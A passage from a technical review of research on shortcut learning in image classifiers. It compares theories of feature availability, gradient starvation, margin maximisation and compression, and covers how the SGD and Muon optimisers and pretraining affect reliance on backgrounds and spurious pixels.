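The second theorem concerns ReLU networks, whose exact kernel is too complicated for the rest of the calculation. The researchers replace part of it with a quadratic, 0.265(1 + u)², where u measures how closely two inputs point in the same direction. The simplified kernel has two patterns with the same eigenvalue, about 0.53L. One is the weighted sum from the linear network. The other is symmetric, with the same value for an input and its negative.

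The third and fourth theorems concern how sensitive each network is to amplification. The researchers compare the function a network learns with the function it would learn if one feature's amplification changed slightly. They measure the match with an alignment score, which equals 1 when the two functions have the same shape, whatever their scale. They differentiate this score repeatedly with respect to each feature's amplification and write the results as ζ_s and ζ_c. A larger absolute value of ζ means the network depends more on that feature.

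For a linear network, every derivative is zero, so the third theorem concludes that the network is unbiased. For a ReLU network, the two features' derivatives are equal up to the eighth. They first differ at the ninth:

|ζ_s| − |ζ_c| = 5670 × (α_s α_c μ_s μ_c)⁸ × (α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²) / L⁹

Everything in this formula except the second bracket is positive, so that bracket decides which feature the network favours. The network leans towards the more amplified feature if

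(α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c²) × (α_s − α_c) > 0

### How much amplification outweighs predictivity?

Under the rule, if the shortcut is the more amplified feature, the network favours it once α_s/α_c is greater than μ_c/μ_s. For a core feature that is right 90% of the time and a shortcut that is right 85% of the time, μ_c/μ_s is about 1.24. The network should therefore favour the shortcut if its amplification is more than about 1.24 times the core feature's, and the core feature if the ratio is lower.

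The same calculation gives thresholds for other shortcuts competing with a core feature of predictivity 0.9.

| Shortcut's predictivity | Amplification ratio above which the shortcut wins |
|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.85 | 1.24 |
| 0.75 | 1.90 |
| 0.60 | 5.06 |

By this rule, modest amplification can be enough to make a network rely on a poor predictor instead of a better one. For comparison, the experiments with deeper networks used amplification ratios of up to 64.

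### What the approximations leave out

The rule gives only the direction of the bias, and in the theory the effect is extremely small. If two features are equally predictive and one is already amplified twice as much as the other, amplifying that one by a further 10% lowers the alignment score by less than one part in 100 trillion. The theory therefore cannot explain the large biases that the same researchers measured in trained networks, or why adding layers increased them.

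The proofs also assume that the features vary very little among examples with the same label. This makes the thresholds in the table hard to interpret, because the formula that turns a mean into a predictivity assumes a standard deviation of 1. If the means stay fixed while the standard deviation shrinks towards zero, both features become almost perfectly predictive. The theory then describes two reliable signals of different strengths, rather than a trade-off between availability and predictivity. Hermann and colleagues checked their approximations by simulating networks with the real ReLU kernel and a small, non-zero variance, and the direction of the bias followed the same trend. But the means in that check were at least 10 standard deviations from zero, so neither feature was likely to predict the wrong label.

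The third theorem also uses "unbiased" in a narrow sense. Suppose an input has the shortcut's typical value for one label and the core feature's typical value for the other. The linear network's single pattern then has the same sign as α_s²μ_s² − α_c²μ_c², so the network follows whichever signal is stronger. The sensitivity measure does not detect this because changing the amplification only rescales the pattern, and the alignment score ignores scale. The small-variance assumption removes a second pattern that training could use to correct the weights. In the experiments, the features varied enough within each label to create that pattern.

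Another weakness is that the proof's sensitivity analysis codes the labels as 0 and 1, whereas the data generator codes them as −1 and +1. If the analysis also used −1 and +1, the two labels' contributions to the symmetric pattern would cancel. The ReLU network would then have the same weighted sum as the linear one, and the measure would show no bias in either network. The theorems show how a nonlinear kernel can respond to amplification, but they are weaker support for the paper's claim that shortcut bias is inevitable in nonlinear networks.

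### Common and rare groups

Lim and colleagues reach a different conclusion about linear networks. They treat the training set as clusters that can differ in size, such as waterbirds over water and waterbirds over land. Each cluster has an average input and some spread around it.

Their first result gives a pattern's eigenvalue, which determines how fast the network learns that pattern. The eigenvalue is the average variance within the clusters plus a term that grows with the size of the clusters aligned with the pattern and with the length of those clusters' average inputs. If most pictures belong to clusters in which bird and background match, the network first learns patterns aligned with those clusters.

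Their second result is about the finished network. If the clusters' average inputs are at right angles to one another, the weight that a linear network gives to the direction of cluster k is, apart from its sign,

w_k = π_k‖μ_k‖ / (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

where π_k is the cluster's share of the data, ‖μ_k‖ is the length of its average input, and V is the average variance within clusters. Suppose two clusters have the same label, one with 45% of the data and the other with 5%, and that their average inputs have length 1. The correct output for both is 1. The formula gives these outputs for a typical picture from each.

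| Variance within clusters | Common cluster | Rare cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.05 |

With almost no variance, the network fits both clusters well. As the variance grows, it fits the rare cluster much worse than the common one. The researchers found the same pattern in a small ReLU network trained on four clusters of points. Cluster size affected the boundary between the labels only when the points were widely spread.

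The assumption of right angles leaves out the important fact that photographs of waterbirds over land resemble photographs of waterbirds over water. What the network learns from common pictures can therefore help it classify rare ones, or hurt it if the shared part is the background.

### Why the two results do not conflict

Lim and colleagues call the small-variance assumption "somewhat risky", and their plots of Waterbirds and coloured MNIST digits show pictures spread out around their clusters. The assumption matters because, in their formula, π_k cancels when V is zero and the weight becomes 1/‖μ_k‖, so cluster size has no effect on the finished network. Hermann and colleagues worked close to that limit, with one cluster for each label and both clusters the same size, so their theorems could not have shown an effect of unequal cluster sizes.

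The papers also measure different things. Hermann and colleagues ask whether amplification pulls a network away from the statistically optimal classifier. Lim and colleagues derive the weights of the linear function with the smallest possible squared error on the training distribution. A linear network with those weights would have no bias relative to the best linear rule, even if it failed on most waterbirds over land. The network favours the common clusters because mistakes on the rare ones add little to the average loss.

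The result about cluster sizes therefore mainly explains how the make-up of the training data leads a network to rely on a shortcut. This is closer to an explanation based on predictivity than availability, although both affect the eigenvalues, which grow with cluster size and signal strength.

### Scoring availability with the kernel

Lim and colleagues use the same idea to score labels in real datasets. They calculate the kernel from a network's gradients on a sample of pictures, then measure how closely a proposed labelling matches the patterns with the largest eigenvalues:

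availability = Σ (λ_i / √Σλ_j²) × (overlap of the labelling with pattern i)²

A labelling scores highly if it consists mostly of patterns the network learns quickly. The researchers compared the true labels with a "shortcut label" for each dataset. For CelebA, this label counts only blonde women as blonde. For the digits, it depends only on colour or on whether a small patch is present.

The paper also defines a score called predictability, the average product of the true label and the shortcut label when both are coded as −1 or +1. A shortcut label that was wrong 5% of the time would score 0.90 by that formula. The paper reports 0.950 for such labels, so its figures seem to be rates of agreement, which is what predictivity means here. The last two columns below show how much the shortcut label's availability exceeded the true label's after 1,000 training steps, with the spread over five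 runs.

| Dataset | Predictability of shortcut label | Availability gap, cross-entropy loss | Availability gap, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.987 | 0.015 ± 0.045 | 0.018 ± 0.008 |
| CelebA | 0.991 | 0.020 ± 0.016 | 0.026 ± 0.009 |
| Coloured MNIST | 0.950 | 0.098 ± 0.013 | 0.083 ± 0.004 |
| Patched MNIST | 0.950 | 0.016 ± 0.006 | 0.012 ± 0.005 |

In every row, the average gap favours the less predictive label, as the availability hypothesis predicts. The evidence is clearest for coloured digits. For the photographs, the two labels are nearly identical, so their scores could not have differed much. The networks' test answers also matched the two labels almost equally well, at about 83% and 82% on Waterbirds and 95.3% and 95.1% on CelebA.

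The score depends on the network as well as the pictures. In a set of dog and cat pictures where most of the cats were dark, the shortcut label was more available than the true label to a ResNet-18 trained from random weights. The true label was more available to a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet, which includes many dogs and cats.

### When there are several shortcuts

The availability score failed when Lim and colleagues shrank the birds in Waterbirds by 40% and trained a ResNet-18 from random weights. They tested two shortcut labels. One counted only waterbirds over water as waterbirds, and the other used the background alone. The network's final answers matched the background label most closely, even though that label had a lower availability score than the true label.

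The researchers traced the failure to a third shortcut. Because most of the training pictures show landbirds, the network at first classified every picture as a landbird. Any labelling with few waterbirds resembles this constant answer and scores highly, whether or not it is related to the background. The background label marks more pictures as waterbirds than the true label does, which lowers its score.

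This could also affect the comparison for ordinary Waterbirds. The shortcut label has slightly fewer waterbirds than the true label, so it is a little closer to calling every image a landbird, which may explain part of its small advantage in the table. Repeating the measurement with equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds would remove the problem.

The kernel score is also a better guide to how quickly a network learns a feature than to how much the finished network will use it. Lim and colleagues point out that as a cluster's average input gets longer, their eigenvalues grow but the final weight eventually shrinks. A smaller weight can still have a large effect on the output when the input is longer, but the speed of learning alone does not determine the size of that effect.

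### Gradient starvation

A slower feature may never catch up if learning the faster one removes the reason to learn it. Most image classifiers train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. With labels of −1 and +1, the cross-entropy loss for one picture is

log(1 + e^(−m))

where m, the margin, is the label multiplied by the network's output. The margin is positive if the answer is right and grows with the network's confidence. A picture's influence on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This equals 0.5 when the margin is 0, but only about 0.007 when the margin is 5. Once the background has raised a picture's margin to 5, that picture has about 75 times less influence on the weights, including the weights that could learn to recognise the bird.

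Tachet, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, coined the term "gradient starvation" for cases where features that appear often in a class slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the idea to features of different strengths. They illustrate it with a book of chess games in which a red arrow marks the best move. A network that learns to follow the arrows makes no mistakes on the book, so training does not push it to learn chess. They see the failure to learn chess as the problem, since learning the arrows as well would do no harm.

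Their formal definition uses z_j, the finished network's response to feature j, and s_i, the strength of feature i. Feature i starves feature j if

dz_j / d(s_i²) < 0

so that making one feature stronger weakens the response to the other. They prove that this happens when a stronger feature and a weaker one are slightly mixed together in the training examples. The proof assumes a very wide network with a fixed kernel, two labels, cross-entropy loss and a small penalty on large weights.

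In one demonstration, researchers trained a network with 500 hidden units on two crescents of points. When a straight line could not separate the crescents, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they moved the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the crescents, the network used mainly the horizontal coordinate and placed its boundary very close to the points. Training for longer, changing the optimiser and adding common forms of regularisation did not bring back the curved boundary.

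Pezeshki and colleagues also tested a remedy that follows from the theory, called spectral decoupling. It penalises the square of the network's output, which stops the margins from growing so large. They applied it to coloured digits whose colour matched the label in 80% or 90% of training images but only 10% of test images. Because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, a classifier using the digits could reach at most 75% accuracy. Ordinary training reached 23.7% on the test images, and training with the penalty reached 68.4%. This shows that a network can learn the digits with the penalty, but the researchers chose its strength using the test conditions, and someone without that information might not find the right setting.

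The penalised network still used the colour. On blank images that showed only the colour, it made as many mistakes as the ordinary network but was much less confident, so when a digit was present, the digit's shape could outweigh the colour. This fits the starvation account, in which the problem is the network's failure to learn a feature.

Hermann and colleagues object that the theory's measure of strength mixes availability with predictivity, which limits the theory as a test of availability. The measure comes from a matrix that combines the network's gradients with the labels, so a feature can be strong because it is easy to extract or because it often matches the label.

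### The pull towards large margins

Gradient starvation does not explain what happens to the mismatched pictures. A picture of a waterbird over land has a small or negative margin in a network that uses the background, so it still strongly influences the weights. *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains why a network might memorise such pictures instead of learning the bird.

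In one experiment, a linear model received 300 numbers per example. One was a core feature that always matched the label. Another was a shortcut that matched it 90% of the time and was 10 times as large. The other 298 were random noise. The best possible classifier would use only the core feature. After 50,000 passes through 1,000 examples, the model classified every training example correctly, with a loss of about one billionth. But it classified fewer than 40% of examples correctly in a test set where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

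The model had ample time to learn the core feature, so Puli and colleagues point to the solution that cross-entropy favours, rather than slow learning, as the explanation. A larger margin always lowers this loss, which never quite reaches zero. When a linear model can separate the labels, gradient descent therefore keeps increasing the weights, and their direction approaches that of the maximum-margin solution. This solution is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

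When the shortcut is large, using it and memorising the exceptions takes less weight than using the core feature, which is always right. A core feature of size 1 needs a weight of 1, while a shortcut of size 10 needs a weight of only 0.1, so the squared weights are 1 and 0.01. The shortcut gives the wrong answer for mismatched examples, but the model can correct those individually using their noise. With 10 mismatched examples and 1,000 noise values, the squares of the extra weights would add up to about 0.04. Chance similarities between examples would raise this somewhat, but the total would remain far below the 1 required for the core feature.

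Puli and colleagues prove that this happens when mismatched examples are rare enough, the shortcut is large enough and there are enough noise values. It can happen even if the model has fewer weights than training examples. On new mismatched examples, the memorised noise doesn't help, and the model does no better than chance.

Their result also limits the claim that linear networks are unbiased. Hermann and colleagues trained with squared error and gave their networks no noise values that could be used to memorise exceptions. When a linear model is trained with cross-entropy and has such noise values, it can rely heavily on an amplified feature even though another feature is more predictive. Both features are equally simple here, so simplicity bias does not explain the preference either.

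### Is the margin the only cause?

Puli and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the loss so that it rises again when a margin becomes too large. This encourages the network to give every example about the same margin. In their linear task, with fewer input dimensions than training examples, the margins can all be exactly equal only if the model uses the core feature alone.

They tried four losses of this kind on photographs. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst of the four groups rose from 70.8% to between 75.9% and 80.5%. On CelebA, it rose from 72.8% to between 79.4% and 82.8%. These are averages of only two runs, and the researchers used group labels in the validation data to choose the settings. All four losses still did better than ordinary training when the settings were chosen without those labels.

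One of the four is the same penalty that Pezeshki and colleagues derived from gradient starvation, so its success cannot show which explanation is right. Puli and colleagues argue that the starvation proof does not cover their linear task, which breaks one of the proof's assumptions, yet the penalty works there. Their own account does cover the task. But in both accounts the network becomes very confident using one feature, so limiting that confidence should help whichever is right.

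Lim and colleagues offer evidence that large margins are not the whole cause. They show that strengthening the penalty on a linear network's output makes the relative weights of its patterns approach those that squared error would produce. Squared error does not reward ever larger margins, but a linear network trained with it still favours common clusters over rare ones. In a network trained with squared error, the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same proportion and leaves the decision boundary unchanged.

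Their experiments support this. Pretrained ResNet-18s made similar predictions on Waterbirds and CelebA when trained with cross-entropy, squared error or cross-entropy with the penalty. On coloured digits, a small network reached about 92% accuracy with each loss, compared with more than 98% on ordinary digits. These tests do not show that controlling the margin is useless, because they used one fixed penalty strength, whereas Puli and colleagues tuned theirs for each dataset.

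The two sets of theorems differ because they make different assumptions about the core feature. Puli and colleagues give it the same value in every example with the same label, so a linear model can make all the margins equal. In the clusters that Lim and colleagues study, examples with the same label vary in every direction, and no linear function gives them all the same margin. Photographs of birds are closer to the clusters in this respect, because the birds vary in pose, species and lighting.

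The experiments of Hermann and colleagues raise the same difficulty for both rival explanations. Their networks, including those for the circles and squares, were trained on squared error but still favoured larger or more amplified features. Squared error does not push margins to grow without limit. It does have a simple form of starvation, because a picture stops influencing the weights once the output equals its label, but the published proof of starvation does not cover this loss.

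### Networks whose kernel changes

A fixed kernel describes a network that combines patterns already available in its starting weights. Ordinary networks also build new internal features as they train, so their kernels change. Researchers still use fixed kernels because they make the mathematics manageable. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), for example, uses one to explain simplicity bias. It also assumes that separate sets of weights process the core and non-core features, so in its analysis the two can't compete for the same weights.

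LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid both simplifications in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*. They analyse a two-layer ReLU network in which gradient descent trains both layers on cross-entropy. The core feature is the XOR of two input values, and a third value is a shortcut that a linear rule can use.

They prove that learning goes through distinct phases. Very early, the first-layer weights on the shortcut line up with the signs of the second-layer weights. The two layers then reinforce each other, and the network's response to the shortcut grows exponentially. Once the shortcut has produced large margins on the matched examples, learning slows down, and the XOR signal stays weak. This resembles gradient starvation, but the proof does not assume a fixed kernel.

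At the end of the training period they analyse, the network's accuracy approaches 100% on matched examples and 0% on mismatched ones. Without the shortcut, the same amount of data would have been enough to learn XOR. But the proof for the later phase requires the share of mismatched examples to approach zero as the number of inputs grows. If that share stays constant, as with the 5% in Waterbirds, the researchers find preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR. It also retains the shortcut, and separate groups of hidden units come to represent the two features.

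## Do more data or another optimiser change which feature wins?

LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that a shortcut can displace a core feature even when the network has enough data to learn the core feature on its own. A larger training set or a different optimiser might have changed that result. Experiments with handwritten digits show that both can affect which feature a network relies on, but more data does not always favour the core feature.

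### Learning as compression

Marty and colleagues treat learning as a compression problem. Suppose two people have the same pictures, but only one of them has the labels and wants to send them using as few bits as possible. The sender can describe a model that predicts the labels, then send the bits needed to correct its errors. If the model gives the right label a probability of q, that label takes −log₂ q more bits. This comes to 1 bit if the model is guessing between two labels, and about 0.15 bits if it gives the right one a probability of 0.9. For N pictures, the cost is

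total bits = bits to describe the model + N × average bits per label

The first term is fixed and the second grows with the number of pictures. As the training set grows, the preference therefore shifts from models with short descriptions to models that predict well.

In a made-up example, a model that uses the background takes 100 bits to describe plus 0.5 bits per image, and a model that uses the bird takes 1,000 bits plus 0.1 bits per image. The bird model takes 900 more bits to describe but saves 0.4 bits on every image, so its total is smaller after 900 / 0.4 = 2,250 images.

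A third model might do better still on the training images. If each camera leaves faint marks on its photographs, a network could memorise those marks and use them to identify where a photograph was taken and what its background implies there. Suppose this model needs 10,000 bits plus 0.01 bits per image. Beyond 100,000 images, it needs fewer bits than the bird model.

| Images | Background model | Bird model | Camera-mark model |
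|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 600 bits | 1,100 bits | 10,010 bits |
| 10,000 | 5,100 bits | 2,000 bits | 10,100 bits |
| 1,000,000 | 500,100 bits | 101,000 bits | 20,000 bits |

The theory predicts that a network will use the background if it is trained on fewer than 2,250 images, the bird if it is trained on between 2,250 and 100,000, and the camera marks if it is trained on more. The camera marks would not help with photographs from a new camera.

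### Counting the cost of a model

The shortest possible description of a model is impossible to compute in general, so Marty and colleagues estimate its length with a method called prequential coding. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. After each label, both retrain the network on all the labels sent so far, then use it to encode the next one. The receiver ends up with the trained network without the sender ever having to describe it. The cost of the model is the number of extra bits spent while the network was still learning:

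model cost ≈ sum over images of (loss at that stage − loss of the finished network)

If a network guessed on the first 1,000 images and was then right every time, its model would have a description length of 1,000 bits. In practice, the researchers retrain only at several increasing dataset sizes, because each measurement requires training a network from scratch.

This quantity is the amount of data a network needs to learn a feature, so it is close to a measure of availability. Amplifying a feature would barely change the length of the shortest program that uses it, but could let a network learn the feature from fewer images. Two features that seem equally simple, such as the colours of a large circle and a small square, could therefore require different amounts of data.

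The measurement also avoids the circularity in many accounts of availability. The researchers train a separate network on each feature and shuffle the other features so that they carry no information about the label. The measurement therefore does not depend on which feature wins when a network can use several. It may still partly depend on predictivity, because a network usually needs more examples to learn from a feature that is often wrong.

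### Coloured, watermarked digits

To test the theory, Marty and colleagues trained small fully connected networks to tell whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's shape was the core feature. In one group of images, low digits were green and high digits were red, and in the other the colours were reversed.

In the first test, 75% of the images came from one group, so colour alone gave the right label 75% of the time. A model that used only colour would need about 0.81 bits per image to encode the labels, while one that recognised every digit would need none after learning. As the theory predicts, the networks relied on colour when they had few training images and on the digit when they had many.

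The switch from colour to digit came earlier when colour was less predictive. By the formula, if colour were right 95% of the time, the colour model would use only 0.29 bits per image, and the digit model would need almost three times as many images to make up for the extra bits it uses at the start.

The second test had equal numbers of images from the two groups, so colour alone did not predict the label. The researchers flipped 15% of the labels, which limited the digit to a predictivity of 0.85. Each image now had a watermark, a column of 32 pixels drawn from a bank of 50 patterns for its group. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could tell which group an image came from and therefore which label its colour indicated. Colour and watermark together gave the label every time, although neither predicted it alone, as with the two bits in an XOR.

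Here the networks relied on the digit most at intermediate dataset sizes. With still more images, they switched to the watermarks, though relying on these would fail on images with unfamiliar patterns. Larger banks of patterns delayed the switch because the networks had more to memorise. Limiting the training data can therefore keep a network from learning a complex but unreliable feature.

Across all versions of the task, the predicted switching points were close to the observed ones, with a correlation of 0.976. The theory predicts a sudden switch because each of its candidate models uses only one kind of feature, but real networks switched gradually. Marty and colleagues have so far tested the theory only on these small images, and photographs have many partly predictive features that are harder to separate.

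The two switches are different kinds of failure. A network that uses colour when the digit is more predictive is relying on a shortcut. The watermark is harder to learn than the digit, but the statistically optimal classifier would also use it, because combining it with colour predicts the training labels better. Switching to the watermark is therefore not shortcut bias by Hermann and colleagues' definition, and the network that does so fails only when the watermarks change.

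The noisy-number experiment by Shah and colleagues is a harder test of the theory, because its networks did not use 49 perfect but more complicated features despite having 40,000 examples. The simple feature was right 95% of the time, and at 0.29 bits per example, its errors would add about 11,500 bits. The theory can explain the result only if learning the complicated features takes at least that many more bits than learning the simple one. If a network could learn one of them from 5,000 examples, the theory predicts it would have switched to that feature. Training networks on the complicated features alone, with fewer and fewer examples, would show whether the theory can explain the result.

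### How Muon differs from gradient descent

A model's cost in this theory depends on how the network learns, which includes the optimiser. SGD is ordinary gradient descent on batches of images. Muon, a newer optimiser that several companies use to train large language models, treats the gradient for each layer as a matrix G and splits it into separate directions:

G = U S Vᵀ

U and V contain the directions, and S contains the strength of the gradient along each one. SGD subtracts a multiple of G from the weights. Muon subtracts a multiple of UVᵀ, which leaves out the strengths. If the gradient is eight times as strong in one direction as in another, SGD moves the weights eight times as far in that direction, while Muon moves them equally far in both. (Both optimisers usually average the gradient over recent steps first.)

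In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) compare gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon in theory, using a two-layer linear network. The network starts from tiny weights and learns several unrelated features, each with a strength s. The time needed to learn a feature is proportional to 1/s under gradient descent and to √s under the simplified Muon.

Suppose one feature has a strength of 4 and another has a strength of 1. Gradient descent learns the strong feature four times as fast, much as the kernel theory predicts for patterns with large eigenvalues. Muon learns both at the same rate, and it finishes learning the weak feature in half the time the strong one takes because there is less of it to learn.

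Strength here means how much the inputs vary together with the labels, so it combines availability and predictivity, like the measure used in the theory of gradient starvation.

### A digit and a pixel

Dragutinović and colleagues then trained a small convolutional network on MNIST digits with one extra pixel, whose position indicated the digit. The network could therefore predict every label from either the digit's shape or the pixel's position. They tested it on digits without the pixel, and on images in which the pixel indicated a different digit.

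With SGD, the network relied on the digit alone for much of early training and began to use the pixel later. With Muon, it was already using the pixel when its accuracy on digits without the pixel peaked. When the digit and the pixel conflicted at the end of training, the network trained with SGD followed the digit more often than the pixel, and the network trained with Muon did the opposite.

Both networks represented both features throughout. A linear decoder trained on the last hidden layer could identify either the digit or the pixel perfectly, so the choice of optimiser affected how much weight the networks gave each feature in their answers.

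The linear theory explains the order of learning better than it explains the final preference. It predicts that gradient descent and Muon will eventually reach the same solution, but these networks finished with opposite preferences. It also assumes the features are unrelated, but the digit and pixel always agreed during training.

### Turning up the pixel

The researchers also varied the pixel's brightness, which is an unusually clean way to change availability. Because the background of an MNIST image is plain black, a dim pixel in a known position identifies the digit as reliably as a bright one. Brightness therefore works like amplification in Hermann and colleagues' generator.

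SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel when the pixel had been dim during training, but Muon did better when it had been bright. Dragutinović and colleagues explain this by the order of learning. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which helps if that feature is the digit and hurts if it is the pixel. Muon learns the two together, so its results depend less on which is stronger.

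They found the same crossover when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel. In this version, all the optimisers reached almost perfect peak accuracy on digits without the pixel, so the researchers compared them on images where the two features conflicted.

This explanation fits an earlier result that seems to favour Muon. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, trained networks on digits whose colour matched the label 99% of the time. Muon did better than two related optimisers on the mismatched digits, especially early in training. Colour accounted for the strongest patterns of variation in these images and digit shape for weaker patterns, so the images resembled those with a bright pixel.

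The evidence on Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, is also mixed. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that Adam is less prone to simplicity bias than SGD and performs better on several datasets with misleading features. But Dragutinović and colleagues found that Adam could do worse than SGD in the pixel test.

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) worked at a larger scale, training a ResNet-18 and an image transformer on ImageNet. Muon gave both networks the highest average accuracy on corrupted photographs, although SGD was slightly better for the ResNet on blurred and digitally distorted images. In the transformer, Muon also spread the network's activity over about twice as many directions as SGD did, as one would expect if it learns more features together. But corruption damages the whole picture,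 so these tests don't show whether a network would rely on the bird or the background when the two conflict.

### Why did the pixel beat the digit before?

In Jacobsen and colleagues' original lone-pixel experiment, removing the pixel made networks misclassify most of the digits. Wolff and Wolff reproduced this failure with SGD, the optimiser that favoured the digit in the newer test. The table compares the invertible network from the original experiment, Wolff and Wolff's ResNet-20, and the small network from the newer test.

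| Network | Optimiser | Passes through the data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invertible network | Adamax, a variant of Adam | 100 | 43% correct without the pixel |
| ResNet-20 | SGD | 50 | Could not classify digits without the pixel |
| Small convolutional network | SGD | 10 | Followed the digit more often in conflicts |
| Small convolutional network | Muon | 10 | Followed the pixel more often in conflicts |

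Dragutinović and colleagues trained for 100 passes to check whether longer training would make the network rely on the pixel. With SGD, accuracy on the conflicting images levelled off, and they saw no sign that the network would eventually switch to the pixel.

Another possible reason is that Wolff and Wolff tested their networks at the end of training, while some of the newer results are peak accuracies. A network that learns the digit first and the pixel later scores higher at its peak than at the end. Finding the peak also requires test images without the pixel, which someone unaware of the shortcut would not have. The brightness comparison uses only peaks, so it does not show which optimiser would have done better at the end of training. But this difference in timing cannot explain the whole disagreement, because the small network trained with SGD still favoured the digit when training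 finished.

The remaining possible explanations are the network and the details of its training. The small network ends in fully connected layers, which can respond directly to a pixel's position, whereas a ResNet averages over positions. The pixel should therefore be easier for the small network to use, but that network relied on it less. The starting weights are a more promising explanation. Dragutinović and colleagues began with very small weights (standard deviation 0.01), and their theory predicts that gradient descent learns features one at a time only when the weights start small. The pixel may also have been brighter relative to the digits in one experiment than in the other. Training both networks with both optimisers on identical images, and testing them at the end of training, would narrow down the possible explanations.

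### Is availability a property of the image?

In the digit-and-pixel test, changing the optimiser reversed which feature won, even though the images and the network were the same. This rules out any account in which the image alone decides the winner. Rules based only on pixel count and noise, like the one Wolff and Wolff proposed, would predict the same winner for both optimisers.

Muon might make the pixel easier to learn relative to the digit, or it might leave each feature as easy to learn as it is with other optimisers and change only how the two compete. We can't tell which from the networks' answers, but we could find out using Marty and colleagues' method. Researchers would train networks on the digit alone and the pixel alone, with each optimiser, and count the images needed. If the pixel had a larger advantage under Muon, its availability would depend on the optimiser.

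In the compression theory, adding data gives more weight to how well each feature predicts the label, without changing how hard the feature is to learn. So when a network switches from colour to the digit as its training set grows, colour is still as available as before.

Properties of the image still matter when the rest of training is unchanged. Brightening the pixel made it more dominant and hurt networks trained with SGD more than those trained with Muon or Adam. The experiments on size and amplification also compared networks trained in the same way, so their conclusions about the direction of the effect stand. But a feature may need a different brightness or size to win in another network or with another optimiser. A claim that a background is more available than a bird should therefore specify the network and how it was trained.

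## How much do large pretrained models still depend on backgrounds?

Experiments on availability mostly use artificial data or a few thousand photographs. A model pretrained on millions of ordinary photographs has seen far more objects in far more settings, so it has had a better chance to learn the objects themselves. Researchers usually measure how much such a model still depends on backgrounds by testing the finished model on images with a changed background. Accuracy drops by about 5 percentage points in some tests and by more than 20 in others.

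### Swapping backgrounds in ImageNet-9

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, sorted part of ImageNet into nine broad classes, such as dogs, fish and vehicles, to make a test called ImageNet-9. They cut out each object and pasted it onto a new background. In the version called Mixed-Same, the background comes from another image of the same class, so a bird might move from one tree to another. In Mixed-Rand, it comes from an image of a random class, so the bird might end up underwater. Their measure is

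background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background in both versions, so the subtraction removes most of their effect.

The gap was 6 to 14 points for networks pretrained on the whole of ImageNet and 13 to 22 points for networks trained only on the nine broad classes. The table compares a ResNet-50 from each group.

| ResNet-50 | Original images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Gap |
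|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on ImageNet | 96.2% | 82.3% | 76.3% | 6.0 |
| Trained on the nine classes | 96.3% | 89.9% | 75.6% | 14.3 |

The pretrained network's gap is less than half the other network's, but the two were almost equally accurate on random backgrounds. The gaps differ because the pretrained network scored lower on Mixed-Same, where either the matching background helped it less or the pasting hurt its accuracy more.

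Xiao and colleagues could not explain why pretraining narrowed the gap. Splitting the nine classes into 144 finer ones reduced it by only 2.3 points, and using 16 times as many training images hardly changed it. In Marty and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits, more data did make networks rely on the digit instead of the colour.

For 87.5% of the objects in the same study, the researchers found at least one background that made a network name the background's class instead. This is a worst case, because they searched through many backgrounds for each object. They also estimate that networks need the original background to classify about 35% of images, meaning that a network classified the original correctly but got the Mixed-Rand version wrong. Some of those errors could come from the pasting or from a misleading new background, rather than from the loss of the old one.

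More accurate ImageNet networks were better at classifying images from the background alone, but they also tended to lose less accuracy when the background was wrong. Progress on ImageNet therefore did not depend only on exploiting backgrounds.

### Adding noise to the object or the background

Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, left backgrounds in place and added random noise to them, then did the same to the objects. They collected object outlines for about 26,000 ImageNet images in ten classes. They froze each pretrained network and trained only a new final layer, as Hermann and colleagues did with their ResNet-50 on altered birds. Their measure, relative foreground sensitivity, is

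RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 × min(ā, 1 − ā))

where a_bg is accuracy when the background is noisy, a_fg is accuracy when the object is noisy, and ā is the average of the two. The score runs from −1 to +1 and is positive if noise on the object does more harm. The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average accuracy. A network that scores 80% with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects has an RFS of 0.2/0.6, or 0.33. One that scores 95% and 75% has the same gap but an RFS of 0.67, because its accuracies left less room for a gap.

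On average, noise on the object did more harm than noise on the background. Ships and birds were the main exceptions, and maps of the networks' attention highlighted water for ships and twigs for birds. CLIP and other networks trained by contrastive learning scored lower than those trained with labels, and adversarially trained ResNets scored lowest. Transformers pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet scored much higher than similar ones trained on the standard version with heavily altered images. Either the amount of data or the alterations could be the reason.

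Background noise can cause errors even in a network that does not use the background as evidence for a label. A ResNet averages its activations over the whole image, so unfamiliar noise anywhere could disturb the result. The score therefore measures sensitivity to background noise, which only partly overlaps with reliance on the background.

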